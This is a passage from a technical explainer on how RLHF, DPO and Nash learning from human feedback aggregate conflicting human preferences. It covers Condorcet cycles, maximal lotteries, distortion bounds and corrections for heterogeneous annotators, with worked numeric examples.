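Another approach is to keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change how much each comparison counts. Hollender and Kraiczy explain why this could help a linear reward. Comparisons between responses with very different features influence the fit more than comparisons between similar ones, and so do comparisons along directions that appear often in the data. A unanimous preference between two similar responses can therefore be outweighed by comparisons between responses that differ more.

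They suggest rescaling every feature difference to the same length. In the earlier example of six responses with different amounts of detail and warmth, the fitted reward ranked C above C′ although all five annotators preferred C′. Rescaling changes the fitted weight for detail from 0.26 to about 0.1 and the weight for warmth from 0.02 to about 1. C′ now scores higher than C, and the whole ranking matches the majority's.

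This won't always work, because Hollender and Kraiczy's guarantee for unanimous preferences also requires the differences to point equally often in every direction. They construct a case where the directions are uniform but the lengths vary, and the guarantee fails. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when the directions are uniform and the lengths are equal.

They also question whether pairwise majority consistency is desirable here. Suppose voters fall into two groups with different ideal directions for the reward. The criterion requires the reward to match the larger group's direction exactly, so it would jump from one direction to the other when one group's share fell from 51% to 49%. A developer may reasonably prefer a reward that moves gradually between the two.

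*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that enforces both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, but their current paper doesn't prove this. It proposes reweighting as a way to approach uniform data, and leaves open how to choose the weights and how much data is needed. Hollender and Kraiczy also cite a proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) on a different problem, which shows that suitable weights can make the Bradley-Terry fit robust to adding near-copies of a response.

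### Why RLHF might work anyway

None of these papers shows that a voting criterion explains the performance of a real language model. Xiao and colleagues describe their study as primarily theoretical, An and colleagues tested their losses on synthetic data, and Hollender and Kraiczy's results are proofs. The clearest evidence from a language model is Maura-Rivero and colleagues' Gemma experiment, which concerns the original problem rather than these explanations and repairs.

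Another, simpler explanation for RLHF's success is agreement among annotators. When they mostly agree, such as about whether a response follows an instruction, the Borda count and majority voting usually pick the same response. InstructGPT's annotators seem to have shared many of the preferences that its reward model learned.

The usual measure of success may also hide the failures. Developers often report the share of comparisons in which people prefer a model's response to a baseline's, and a Borda count favors options with a high average win rate of this kind. Suppose the baseline in the color example gives each color equally often, and ties count as half a win. A model that always answered red would win 63% of comparisons, while one that always answered blue would win 57%. The red model would look better, although three of the five annotators would choose blue over red.

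A direct test of Xiao and colleagues' explanation would need a dataset with at least three responses per prompt and many annotators for each pair. Researchers could train one reward model on a single randomly chosen label per pair, another on all the labels, and a third on the majority labels, then compare them on new prompts where the Borda count and majority voting disagree. If the explanation is right, the model trained on single labels should match the population's majority preference more often than the model trained on all the labels.

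## What happens when group preferences form a cycle?

The repairs in the last section are meant to rank a Condorcet winner first, but some groups don't have one. Suppose a user asks for a weekend trip idea, the responses are a beach, a museum and a hike, and the annotators fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Beach | Museum | Hike |
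| Second third | Museum | Hike | Beach |
| Last third | Hike | Beach | Museum |

Two thirds of annotators prefer the beach to the museum, two thirds prefer the museum to the hike, and two thirds prefer the hike to the beach. Every annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

No reward can fit these win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 2/3 requires a reward gap of log 2, so a perfect fit would need

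r(beach) − r(museum) = log 2,

r(museum) − r(hike) = log 2,

r(hike) − r(beach) = log 2.

The left sides add up to zero because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, but the right sides add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

The best available fit gives all three trips the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true win rates. With equal rewards, RLHF leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, so if the reference model suggested the beach 80% of the time, the trained model would too. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that randomness in training would probably give one option a slightly higher reward in practice. If the beach scored 0.2 more than the others, a policy with λ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities would suggest it 79% of the time.

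### Right order and right probabilities

When group preferences form a cycle, no reward can reproduce the exact win rates under the Bradley-Terry model, or even score the majority's choice higher in every pair. In the trip example, any ranking contradicts at least one of the three majorities.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair ties, a reward with the right order exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. Otherwise we could start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it until we returned to an earlier response, which would complete a cycle. We can rank the unbeaten response first and repeat with the rest.

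Checking every set of three responses is enough to find out whether group preferences contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles.

Matching the probabilities is much harder, because the log odds must add up to zero around every set of three responses. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a win rate of 60%, there is no cycle and the fitted reward gets the order right. But it predicts about 57% for A over B and for B over C, and 63% for A over C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) separates preferences into a linear part, which a set of scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which it can't. The preferences in this example have a cyclic part even though the majorities form a ranking.

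When group preferences don't form a cycle, a reward function can match every majority, but RLHF may not find it. In the earlier color example, rewards of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green would match every majority, but RLHF ranks red first.

### How likely is a cycle?

Liu and colleagues assume that each of m annotators has a strict ranking of all n responses and that these rankings are drawn independently. If there are at least three annotators and every ranking is equally likely, they prove that the majority preferences contain a cycle with probability at least

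1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

A rough calculation shows why. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Thirty responses divide into ten separate sets of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is more than 99%.

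Adding annotators has a much smaller effect. With three responses and equally likely rankings, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% for three annotators to about 8.8% for a very large number. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart describe the result as a limit as the number of annotators grows, but the theorem is about a growing number of responses.

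Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to a less uniform population. Each response has a positive weight, and each annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing the next one with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the same formula holds, with constants that depend on m and the bounds.

This version overstates the problem that cycles pose for reward models. Suppose three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A randomly drawn annotator prefers the first to the second with probability 4/6, the second to the third with probability 2/3, and the first to the third with probability 4/5. These are the Bradley-Terry probabilities for rewards of log 4, log 2 and 0. The same is true for any weights, so the population that annotators come from has no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small, fixed panel of annotators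 has to decide a rapidly growing number of pairs, many of them nearly tied. If the weights differ and the number of responses stays fixed, the cycles disappear as more annotators join.

The theorem also counts a cycle among any three responses, even bad ones that no trained policy would produce. If a fourth trip beat the beach, the museum and the hike, the cycle among those three would still prevent any reward from ordering all four correctly, but it wouldn't affect which trip to suggest.

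A cycle in the population itself requires lasting differences between groups, like those in the trip example. Liu and colleagues drew random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixes were cyclic. That calculation treats every mix as equally plausible, but real disagreement may have more structure. For example, if people differ only in how long an answer they like, Duncan Black's result on single-peaked preferences rules out cycles.

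### Looking for cycles in real data

Measuring how often cycles occur requires several annotators to compare all three pairs among the same three responses. It also requires a correction for chance, because if annotators are indifferent and different people judge each pair, each majority is a coin flip and 25% of triples will look cyclic. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real-world data, but they don't report how common such cycles are.

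*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one Condorcet cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark for language models. But the voters there are metrics, such as accuracy, running time and the number of output tokens, and the options are whole models. A subject also counts as cyclic if any set of three metrics produces a cycle. The result shows that conflicting criteria easily generate cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences between responses do.

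Criteria can conflict in the same way when people judge responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For example, response C might be more honest than A, A more honest than B, and B more helpful than C. Judging the first two pairs by honesty and the third by helpfulness then produces a cycle. The four test sets built this way contain between 216 and 363 examples each. Because the researchers selected these examples for being cyclic, the counts don't estimate how often cycles occur naturally.

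Cycles may also occur when a language model supplies the comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles in models' repeated choices to a mixture of different orderings, each internally consistent. If so, a single judging model can behave like the three groups of annotators, and a developer who treated its contradictions as random errors would miss the separate preferences behind them.

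### Richer features and hidden cycles

A reward model's features can hide a cycle if they don't distinguish the responses involved. Suppose the only feature is whether a trip is outdoors. The beach and the hike must then get the same reward. The beach beats the museum two thirds of the time and the hike beats it one third of the time, so outdoor trips appear to tie with the museum. Adding a feature for whether a trip involves a lot of walking lets the model distinguish all three trips, but no reward can fit the cycle among them.

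Dong and colleagues use an equivalent example to introduce an exact decomposition of the loss. Let φ(x, y) be the features of a response, p the pooled win rate for a pair of responses, and p_φ the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the model. Let Δr be the difference between the rewards of the two responses, and L\* the lowest loss that any prediction of the win rates could achieve. Then

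L(r) − L\* = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(Δr))].

The first term, the embedding loss, measures what the model loses by treating different responses as identical. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a reward fits the win rates that remain visible.

| Features in the trip example | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Outdoors and walking | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

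As features become richer, the embedding loss falls. Dong and colleagues also prove that a lower bound on the frequency of strong cycles rises, although the frequency itself may not rise at every step. They conclude that very simple and very rich features can both be suboptimal, and prove a similar result for DPO.

The example doesn't support the claim that richer features make the fit worse, because the total is the same in both rows. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, extra features can't raise the total, since a reward model doesn't have to use them. The paper's lower bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the averaged win rates, and this limit changes with the features. An ordinary reward model has no such limit. If richer features make it worse, the cause must be something else, such as overfitting or incomplete optimization.

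Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on synthetic data and three real datasets: joke ratings from Jester, sushi rankings, and human judgments of language-model conversations from MT-Bench. They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise comparisons and used pretrained sentence encoders to obtain features. As they kept more feature dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three real datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

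Since extra features can't raise the lowest achievable total, that intermediate minimum probably reflects how they fitted and weighted the scores. The rising agreement cost doesn't measure the frequency of cycles either. It is positive whenever the visible win rates depart from the Bradley-Terry model, which can happen without a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. Of the three datasets, only MT-Bench contains responses from language models.

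The paper also examines whether training the features and the reward together would find the best balance. In ten rounds of a synthetic experiment, the total loss increased. Dong and colleagues prove that their procedure, which makes high-reward responses more common after each round, can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. They call this outcome degenerate, but it isn't necessarily a failure, because a policy that always gave the best response would also satisfy the condition.

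### Choosing a lottery

Another option, when a group may have no best response, is to choose a probability distribution over responses. The majority margin between two responses is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery is a distribution whose expected margin against any other distribution is never negative. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

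We can find the lottery for the trip example by hand. Let b, m and h be the probabilities of suggesting the beach, the museum and the hike. Every majority margin is 1/3. Against someone who always suggests the beach, the lottery gains when it suggests the hike and loses when it suggests the museum, so it avoids losing on average only if h ≥ m. Similarly, it needs b ≥ h against the museum and m ≥ b against the hike. Therefore h ≥ m ≥ b ≥ h, so all three probabilities must be 1/3.

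The probabilities change if the groups have different sizes. Suppose the first and last groups each make up 40% of annotators and the second makes up 20%. The beach then beats the museum 80% of the time, while the museum beats the hike 60% of the time and the hike beats the beach 60% of the time. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 0.6 between the beach and the museum and 0.2 for each of the other pairs, so the lottery selects the hike 60% of the time and the beach and the museum 20% each. The lottery wins exactly half of its comparisons against each trip. RLHF would rank the beach first, because its average win rate is 60%, compared with 50% for the hike and 40% for the museum.

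The lottery favors the hike because the hike beats the beach, which beats the museum by a large margin. These probabilities don't match how many annotators like each trip best. The beach and the hike are each the first choice of 40% of annotators, but the lottery suggests the hike three times as often as the beach.

Maximal lotteries also depend less than a Borda count on which responses the developer includes. In the example with three equal groups, if the developer adds a second beach that everyone likes slightly less than the first, the lottery still gives each original trip a probability of 1/3 and never picks the new beach. The Borda count changes from a three-way tie to ranking the original beach first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule satisfying a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilities.

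### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can't list every possible response to a prompt and solve for the lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed, looks for it through training. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes two responses and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y'|x) that people prefer y to y'. Two policies then compete, each trying to produce the response that people would prefer. For each prompt, the goal is

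max_π min_π' E[P(y ≻ y'|x)],

where y comes from π and y' from π'. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing its behavior alone. Both players face the same game, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent. Without a KL penalty, the result is a maximal lottery.

If a Condorcet winner exists and no pair ties, Liu and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is to produce that winner every time. So in the color example, NLHF would always answer blue. If there is no Condorcet winner, the policy has to randomize, because any single response would lose to some other response. It must also use at least three responses, because with only two, one would beat the other.

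When the policy randomizes, it uses only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. It doesn't necessarily use all of them. Suppose a city tour beats the beach but loses to the museum and the hike, each time by two thirds to one third. All four trips are in the Smith set, but the equilibrium policy still picks each of the original three with probability 1/3 and never picks the tour.

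Liu and colleagues present randomization as a way to preserve minority preferences. They show that with three annotators, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of responses n grows, so NLHF would usually randomize. But this result has the same limitation as their theorem on cycles. With enough annotators from the population with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first response is a Condorcet winner and NLHF would always produce it. NLHF excludes all other responses even if the winner gets only 51% in each comparison.

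Randomizing also doesn't match each person with the response she wants. With three equal groups, every user would get her favorite trip a third of the time and her least favorite a third of the time. A model that could ask whether she wanted to be outdoors would often do better.

### Costs and practical limits

NLHF compares responses with each other, whereas RLHF scores each one separately. A reward model can rank 64 responses with 64 scores, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 judgments. NLHF training doesn't have to compare every pair, but it still has to compare each response with at least one other.

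Cycles can also make training unstable. If one policy always suggests the beach, the other does best by switching to the hike. The first should then switch to the museum, the second to the beach, and so on without end. Training has to dampen this circling, for example by averaging over earlier policies.

In practice, NLHF also includes KL penalties that keep both policies near the reference model, which weakens its guarantees. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the reference model produces each half the time. With a KL weight λ for both policies, the equilibrium odds of A against B are exp(0.1/λ). At λ = 0.1, the policy produces A, the Condorcet winner, only 73% of the time. At λ = 0.01, it produces A more than 99.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues analyze the limit as λ goes to zero.

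The preference model will also make mistakes. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which mistakes matter by replacing the true win rate t in the game with some function of it, Ψ(t). They prove that the policy always produces the Condorcet winner, whenever one exists, if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

If blue's true win rate over red is 60%, a preference model that estimates it at 90% would therefore not change the result, as long as the model also puts red's win rate over blue below 50%. But an estimate of 49% when the true rate is 51% could change it.

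Staying within the Smith set also requires that Ψ, if it is continuous at ½, satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½). For a preference model, this means that the estimates for y over y' and for y' over y must add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

For example, suppose the three trips form the original cycle, and 55% of people prefer each trip to staying home. The preference model correctly estimates that staying home beats each trip 45% of the time, but when it compares two trips, it gives the winner a probability of 60% and the loser 20%, which add up to only 80%. Against an opponent who suggests the three trips equally often, any trip then appears to win (50 + 60 + 20)/3 = 43% of the time, and staying home appears to win 45%. The first policy's equilibrium strategy is to always recommend staying home, even though a majority prefers each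 trip to staying home. Subtracting one of the two estimates for each pair from 100%, then averaging the result with the other estimate, would make them consistent and prevent this failure.

### Why a game can't match people's preferences

A developer may want the policy to reflect how many people prefer each response. If 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B, the policy might produce A 51% of the time. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a preference-matching policy produces each response y to a prompt x with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)).

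This goal conflicts with always producing the Condorcet winner. In the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner unless there are ties. A method that always chooses that response can't give the others their share.

Shi and colleagues prove that giving up the Condorcet guarantee doesn't solve the problem. They consider games in which the payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and the payoff between a response and itself is a constant. They restrict the payoffs this way because a developer can learn the ratio from comparisons of the two responses. No payoff rule of this kind makes the target the only equilibrium for every possible target.

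The result assumes that the payoffs don't depend on the total number of possible responses. Shi and colleagues give a payoff that achieves preference matching if that number is known, but for a language model the number is enormous and usually unknown. The theorem also doesn't cover methods with a KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary RLHF matches preferences if λ = 1 and the reference model produces every response equally often. Real reference models don't do this, but Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Xiao and others that modifies the RLHF objective to achieve preference matching.

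### Tests on language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the game-based approach with RLHF in controlled experiments on language models. They report that the game-based approach was better at following the majority, handling cycles and resisting the influence of irrelevant options. These experiments are a useful check that training can approximate the theory when the experimenter knows the preferences.

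The cyclic test sets in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* check an earlier step, whether a preference model can represent a cycle. A single reward can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so these test sets favor a preference model by design. Neither kind of test shows how much NLHF would improve an assistant trained on ordinary annotators' comparisons. That depends on how often the annotators' preferences form cycles or have a Condorcet winner that RLHF misses, and on whether the preference model can identify the majority in close comparisons.

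## Does optimizing pooled preferences raise average welfare?

A policy can choose the majority's preferred response in every comparison and still leave people worse off on average, because a vote for a response doesn't show how much the voter gains from it. Suppose 60% of annotators value response a 0.2 above response b, while the other 40% value b 0.6 above a, and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with choice sharpness β = 10. The larger group picks a with probability σ(2), or 88%, and the smaller group with probability σ(−6), or 0.2%, so a wins about 53% of comparisons. But average utility is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 lower with a than with b.

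The mismatch comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The smaller group's preference is three times as strong as the larger group's, but it moves the choice probability only 1.3 times as far from 50%. Once someone is almost certain to choose b, a stronger preference barely raises the probability that she will. If choice probabilities instead rose linearly with the difference in utility, the pooled win rate would depend only on the average difference, and the response with the higher average utility would always win.

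Noisier annotators can give a better collective answer because the curve is nearly straight near zero. If β were 1 in this example, b would win 53% of comparisons.

### Measuring the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility this can cost. They let each person's utilities range from 0 to 1 and write the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model as a budget τ. If W(π) is the average utility that people get from policy π, the distortion of a training method is the largest possible value of

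max W(π) / W(π_method),

where the maximum covers every policy π within the KL budget. The worst case is over all populations, reference models and budgets, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can deliver as little as half of the achievable average utility.

If each person answers one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

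D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

D(β) is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β. If a person picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D(β) is about 2.35.

The proof uses an example with one valuable response among many ordinary ones. At β = 4.6, 2.3% of people value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.0229, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but the comparisons don't reveal which response it is. With enough responses to choose from, any method will probably fail to select it.

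Collecting several answers from each person could expose the minority, because its members would keep choosing the same response. Even then, the bound applies to any method that picks a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other response by majority. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. This seemingly harmless property of a voting rule can rule out the response with the highest average utility.

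### Why Nash learning has the best guarantee

NLHF, which trains a policy to hold its own against any rival policy, achieves this bound exactly. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines that bound it. If p(x, y) is the pooled win rate of x over y, then

p(x, y) − ½ ≤ β[L W(x) − ℓ W(y)],

where L = ¼ is the curve's slope at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is its average slope from 0 to β. NLHF's policy π wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy within the KL budget, including the policy π\* with the highest average utility. Therefore 0 ≤ L W(π) − ℓ W(π\*), and W(π\*)/W(π) can't exceed L/ℓ, which is D(β).

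At β = 4.6, NLHF therefore delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. This holds for any reference model, any KL budget and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

RLHF ranks responses by Borda count. The proof of its distortion bound has to apply the inequality twice, which gives an upper bound of D(β)² when the KL constraint doesn't bind. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations on which RLHF does worse than NLHF's guarantee. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

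| Method | Worst case at β = 4.6, no binding KL constraint | Worst case with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.35 | At least 2.35 |
| NLHF | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between 3.15 and 5.51 | Grows at least exponentially with β |

When developers use a KL penalty instead of a fixed budget, NLHF's guarantee compares its policy only with policies that are no farther from the reference model than its own. A method that left the reference model unchanged would satisfy this guarantee perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't show that training moved the model far enough to help anyone.

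### How a KL constraint can mislead RLHF

The exponential result relies on a response that dominates the comparisons but cannot be reached during training. The version below uses β = 10.

| Response | Utility for 1 person in 2,000 | Utility for everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 |

Suppose a and b each make up only one in 10,000 of the responses that annotators see, so nearly all comparisons involve c. Most people strongly prefer c and almost never choose a or b over it, so the data barely reflect their mild preference for a over b. The tiny minority nearly always chooses b over c. Overall, b beats c 5.5 times in 10,000, while a beats c only 3.7 times in 10,000. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above a, although a would win 73% of direct comparisons with b.

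Without a KL constraint this mistake is harmless, because RLHF chooses c. But suppose the reference model produces a and b about half the time each and c almost never. A KL budget of 1 is enough to move all the probability from a to b, which requires a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, but not enough to make c common. RLHF moves almost all the probability to b, though moving it to a would give people about 200 times as much utility on average. NLHF would favor a, because it uses the direct comparison. For larger β, the minority can shrink in proportion to e^(−β), while a's average utility has to fall only in proportion to 1/β, so the ratio of a's average utility to b's grows exponentially.

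This construction requires an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. Response c must be astronomically unlikely under the reference model, since even a 0.05% chance of producing it would double the average utility of RLHF's policy. Developers often draw the responses they compare from the reference model, which would rule out the construction. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

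RLHF's distortion has no upper limit when developers choose the two responses in a pair together rather than independently. This can happen even when the KL constraint isn't binding. Suppose three equally large groups all value one response at 0.333, and a new response is worth 0 to one group and 0.472 to the other two. At β = 10, the new response wins 55% of comparisons, although average utility falls to 0.315. Gölz and colleagues extend this into a chain in which each response beats the one before it and average utility falls toward zero. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbors in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step and RLHF selects the worst response. A developer who compared each new model mainly with its predecessor would collect comparisons in this pattern, though the models wouldn't necessarily get worse.

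### Worst cases and ordinary data

A method with a better worst case can still do worse on a particular population. Suppose three of five annotators value blue at 1, red at 0.7 and green at 0, while the other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. At β = 10, blue beats red 57% of the time and green 60% of the time, so NLHF without a KL penalty always answers blue, for an average utility of 0.60. RLHF chooses red, which has the highest Borda count because it almost always beats green. Red also has the highest average utility, 0.82.

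The populations used to derive the bounds are also unusual. They combine a small group with a great deal at stake and a large group that hardly cares, in exactly the proportions needed to hide the difference in the pooled preferences.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives some idea of how often a related problem arises in survey data. It estimates how groups of respondents value the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then simulates pairwise comparisons. Changing how often each answer appears in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Average utility doesn't depend on which comparisons a developer collects, so when the top answer changes, at least one of the two top answers must fail to maximize it. The counts don't measure how much utility people would lose.

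### Perfect rankings from one annotator

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that a model can face this kind of loss even without disagreement between people. It can happen when a single annotator ranks everything perfectly, because different prompts favor different strategies.

One account treats a pretrained model as a set of strategies and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. The model can't distinguish every prompt, so it has to use the same strategy for many that look alike, and each of those prompts influences which strategy it learns. For example, if a model can't tell three planning requests apart in advance and has three ways to handle them, it must use one way for all three.

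| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total utility | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Check each step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Search for an unusual plan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

Checking each step gives the highest total utility, but the Borda count selects direct answers, which also beat checking on two of the three requests. If checking were worth only 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the rankings would be the same and direct answers would be the right choice. Even with unlimited error-free rankings, and the ability to request new ones during training, the developer could not tell the two cases apart.

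Whitfill and Slocum made the same point about trade-offs between prompts with their example of the medical correction. Zhao and colleagues show that for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only rankings, there is some set of utilities for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √|S|, where |S| is the number of strategies. They assume that there are far more prompts than strategies or internal categories of prompt.

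To see where the square root comes from, suppose a model has 100 strategies and can't distinguish ten equally large groups of prompts, each of which ranks a different strategy first. Any method must use at least one group's favorite no more than 10% of the time. Suppose this group's prompts get a utility of 1 from their favorite and almost nothing from the rest, while all other prompts get about 0.01 from any strategy. Tiny differences between these utilities preserve each group's ranking. Always using that favorite would give an average utility of 0.109, but the method achieves at most 0.019, almost six times lower.

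Noise in the annotator's choices could supply the missing information, as it does under the usual Bradley-Terry model with a known β. Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise reliably indicates how strong a preference is, and they show that the benefit disappears under a different choice rule. If the annotator picks each response with probability proportional to its utility, utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt produce the same 90% win rate as utilities of 0.09 and 0.01 on another. The developer can't tell which prompt matters more, and the worst-case factor grows in proportion to |S|.

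Direct ratings are a more promising remedy. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule by Amanatidis and colleagues that keeps distortion below a constant if the number of numerical ratings grows in proportion to log²|S|. The ratings could flag especially poor responses or record how strong a preference is. But they must reflect true utility, and how to collect such ratings in practice remains an open question.

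### Why reasoning may suffer more

Zhao and colleagues expect rankings to do more harm to reasoning than to instruction following or safety training. Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they question a step and try another. Like checking each step in the planning example, backtracking is a small drawback on easy problems and can prevent a wrong answer on hard ones. Models also have trouble predicting when it is needed. Gemini 2.0 Pro classified the vast majority of backtracking in responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as serving no purpose.

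Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, compared two correct responses to each of 50 math and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The result was similar with InstructGPT's labeling instructions and with a brief request to choose the better response. Training on such choices would discourage backtracking even if backtracking raised overall accuracy.

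The experiment measures only the penalty for backtracking, because both answers were always correct. An annotator who also saw pairs in which the direct response was wrong might favor backtracking often enough to offset the penalty. Human annotators might also choose differently from Gemini, and the penalty should shrink if they see only the final answer. The experiment didn't include training a model on these preferences, so the size of the effect on reasoning ability is unknown.

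### Correcting DPO with linked answers

When the problem is disagreement between people, a developer can recover some of the lost intensity by recording which answers came from the same annotator. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* aims for the policy that maximizes average reward across types of annotator, minus the usual KL penalty. Let h be the average difference in reward between two responses, and V the variance of that difference between people. The pooled win rate is then approximately

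σ(h) + ½ σ''(h) V,

where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic curve, which measures how much it bends. DPO uses only σ(h), as if everyone had the same preferences.

A developer can estimate V from linked answers. Let P be the pooled win rate of a response, and J the probability that a randomly chosen person would pick it both times if she judged the same pair twice, independently. J − P² is the variance between people in their probability of choosing the response, and dividing it by σ'(h)² gives an estimate of V. The developer doesn't have to repeat any questions, because a network can learn J from pairs of different comparisons by the same annotator, although the estimate then depends on how well the network generalizes.

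In the opening example with β = 4, b's average advantage in reward is 4 × 0.12 = 0.48. Response b wins 55% of comparisons, so DPO estimates its advantage at only 0.21. J is 0.394 and P² is 0.306, so the variance in choice probabilities is 0.088. The correction raises the estimate to about 0.33, which removes nearly half of the error. In simulations, making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the policy closer to the best one.

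Suppose there are K equally common types. Exact recovery is possible if someone from every type labels every pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all K agree, but this requires K labels per pair and discards every pair with any disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all K chose y rather than all choosing y' are the product of the individual odds, so the log odds are the sum of the K differences in reward, or K times the average difference. A modified DPO loss can use this relationship to learn the best policy.

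In the example, five annotators could represent the population, three from the larger group and two from the smaller one. At β = 4, they unanimously choose a in 0.23% of comparisons and b in 2.50%. The log odds in favor of b are 2.4, and dividing by five gives exactly 0.48. But the annotators disagree on more than 97% of comparisons, all of which the loss excludes.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods with more than three types. If a loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and reference model assign, it must ignore every disagreement to reach the best policy with unlimited data. A developer can therefore accept an approximate answer, as the correction does, or discard most of the labels. The third option is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores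 and relabel the comparisons with the average before running DPO. This uses all the data, but it takes more training and storage and requires knowing each annotator's type.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated annotator types who preferred responses of different lengths, the unanimous-only loss raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which isn't possible with real annotators. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of this gain would remain if pairs without unanimous labels had to be discarded.

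### Comparing one person's utility with another's

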